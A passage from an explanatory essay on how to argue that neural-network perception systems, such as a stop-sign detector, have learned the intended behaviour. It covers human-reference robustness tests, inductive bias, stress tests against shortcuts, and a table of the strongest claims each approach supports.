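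Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm" and "head", but nobody has a complete definition of those parts in pixels either. They suggest describing the body with a jointed wire frame that software can fit to the image. Even that approach relies partly on learning from examples, so it still needs data.

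### Using people as the reference

Another option is to define the intended behaviour by what people can do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either. People's answers then take the place of a written definition of a car or a stop sign.

Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Some images were originals and others had one of eight distortions, such as frost, blur or altered brightness. Each distorted image had a score for visual change, from 0 for no visible loss of quality to nearly 1 for severe damage. The answers were used to find the score at which people's performance dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost on ImageNet photographs. The first requirement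 is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with up to that much frost as on the originals. The second is that its answers stay the same when that frost is added, which developers can check without labels.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result is less bad than it sounds. Passing required proof that frost caused no drop in performance, so a network that frost didn't affect at all would pass only about 5% of the time. The test was more lenient towards people, since the permitted range extended until their performance had clearly fallen.

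ResNet-50, for example, scored 99.5% on the original images and 99.1% on images with random noise. Given the uncertainty that Hu and colleagues report for that comparison, a network would have to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, which ResNet-50 could not do without exceeding 100%. Larger test batches would reduce the uncertainty, and developers could state a small permitted drop, such as 0.5 percentage points. Some networks would still fail, including one trained on small, low-resolution photographs, whose score fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

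The method requires little human effort, with 5,000 answers, or about 1,000 seconds of viewing, for each distortion. But the thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of image. For example, the threshold for frost was 0.61 on the low-resolution photographs instead of 0.84. The choice of distortions also depends on the list of hazards used. Hu and colleagues used a computer vision checklist with 954 entries about images, and tested one distortion for each of eight entries.

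The answers also depend on which question developers ask. Many people would say the insurance poster contains a stop sign, but most would probably say a driver doesn't have to stop for it. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that developers of medical and other safety-critical systems may want their systems to do better than people, not just match them.

### Learners that favour the intended rule

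Underdetermination doesn't by itself rule out learning the intended function. People also learn from a limited number of examples, and a learner doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit its data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that did would classify about 0.1% of new photographs correctly, whereas the ResNet-50s classified 75.9% correctly. Their inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into their design and training, clearly favours functions close to the intended one, at least on ordinary photographs.

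Developers can sometimes choose that bias. The network that learned the location of stars and moons was fully connected, so it treated each position in the image separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would prevent this shortcut because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that building in such assumptions needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary tests.

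This works best when developers can express an assumption as a simple property of the network. Nobody knows how to build in the assumption that somebody with authority put a sign there for drivers in this lane. A network's natural bias can also be wrong. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data alone rarely constrain a model enough and can't replace assumptions. A safety case should therefore state which assumptions are built into the network's design and test whether they hold.

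### Independent tests and specific doubts

Verification data test the behaviour the network acquired, so they can be used without establishing what the training data encode. They can also reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Suppose a second team, which knew nothing about the pattern in the stars-and-moons images, placed its own stars and moons in random corners. A network that relied on location would be right half the time, so its chance of classifying all of 20 such images correctly would be about one in a million.

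This depends on the second team having different habits from the first. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Developers can compare results across groups, test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one thing in an image and see whether the model's output changes.

Stress tests also suit arguments that list specific doubts and remove them one at a time, like those built around Adelard's defeaters. *E-LENS* (2025) uses the broader term "assurance weakeners" for problems in a safety case such as missing evidence and logical fallacies. The best defence of this approach is that developers only have to rule out the functions that a network might plausibly learn and that could cause harm, rather than each of the 16.8 million, and one test can eliminate a large group of them.

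For example, a reviewer might suspect that the detector relies on the post rather than the sign. The team could edit the post out of 300 photographs. If none of the detections changed, they could be 95% confident that removing the post would change fewer than 1% of detections on similar images. That would be evidence against the detector having learned any function that depends strongly on the post.

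A network could still rely on the post only when the sign is dirty, and photographs of clean signs wouldn't reveal this. The list of doubts, like a list of operating conditions, may also be incomplete. Removing nine doubts out of ten therefore doesn't make a team 90% sure that the detector is safe, and the remaining doubt may be the most serious one.

### What differs from conventional software

Engineers who write conventional software face some of the same problems. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 assumes that safety requirements are complete, but in practice they often aren't. The people who specified the brake controller may not have thought about trailers, and may not know what they want until somebody asks. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore doubtful for conventional software too. Pai explains that aviation regulators accept conventional software without a failure probability,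 relying instead on a rigorous process for finding and correcting development errors.

The main difference is in premise 4. Two programmers given the same incomplete requirement may write different programs, much as two random seeds produce different networks. But a reviewer can find the difference between the programs by reading them, while the difference between two of the 50 ResNet-50s will probably appear only in tests on pixelated photographs or similar inputs.

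The effects of a repair are also easier to trace in a program than in a neural network. A programmer can usually find which other parts of the program use the corrected code, while retraining a detector can change its behaviour on unrelated signs. The difference is smaller for very large programs, which no one person fully understands, and would shrink if researchers learned to interpret networks reliably.

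### The strongest claim each reply supports

Each reply supports something narrower than the claim that the data encode the intended behaviour. For the stop-sign detector, a developer could reasonably aim for these claims:

| Reply | Strongest claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Partial specification | The car never acts on a detection that breaks a written condition | Software checks the condition on every detection and measures it correctly |
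| Human reference | Distortions that don't impair people's recognition of stop signs reduce the detector's accuracy by no more than a stated amount | The developers measured people on the same task, distortions and kind of image |
| Inductive bias | The network's design prevents a named shortcut, such as relying on position in the image | The finished network really has that property |
| Independent verification data | With 95% confidence, this version misses fewer than 1% of signs in the sampled conditions | At least 299 independent, correctly labelled tests without a miss |
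| Removal of doubts | For each listed shortcut, tests would probably have revealed a dependence above a stated size, and none did | The altered images are realistic and include the conditions in which the shortcut would matter |
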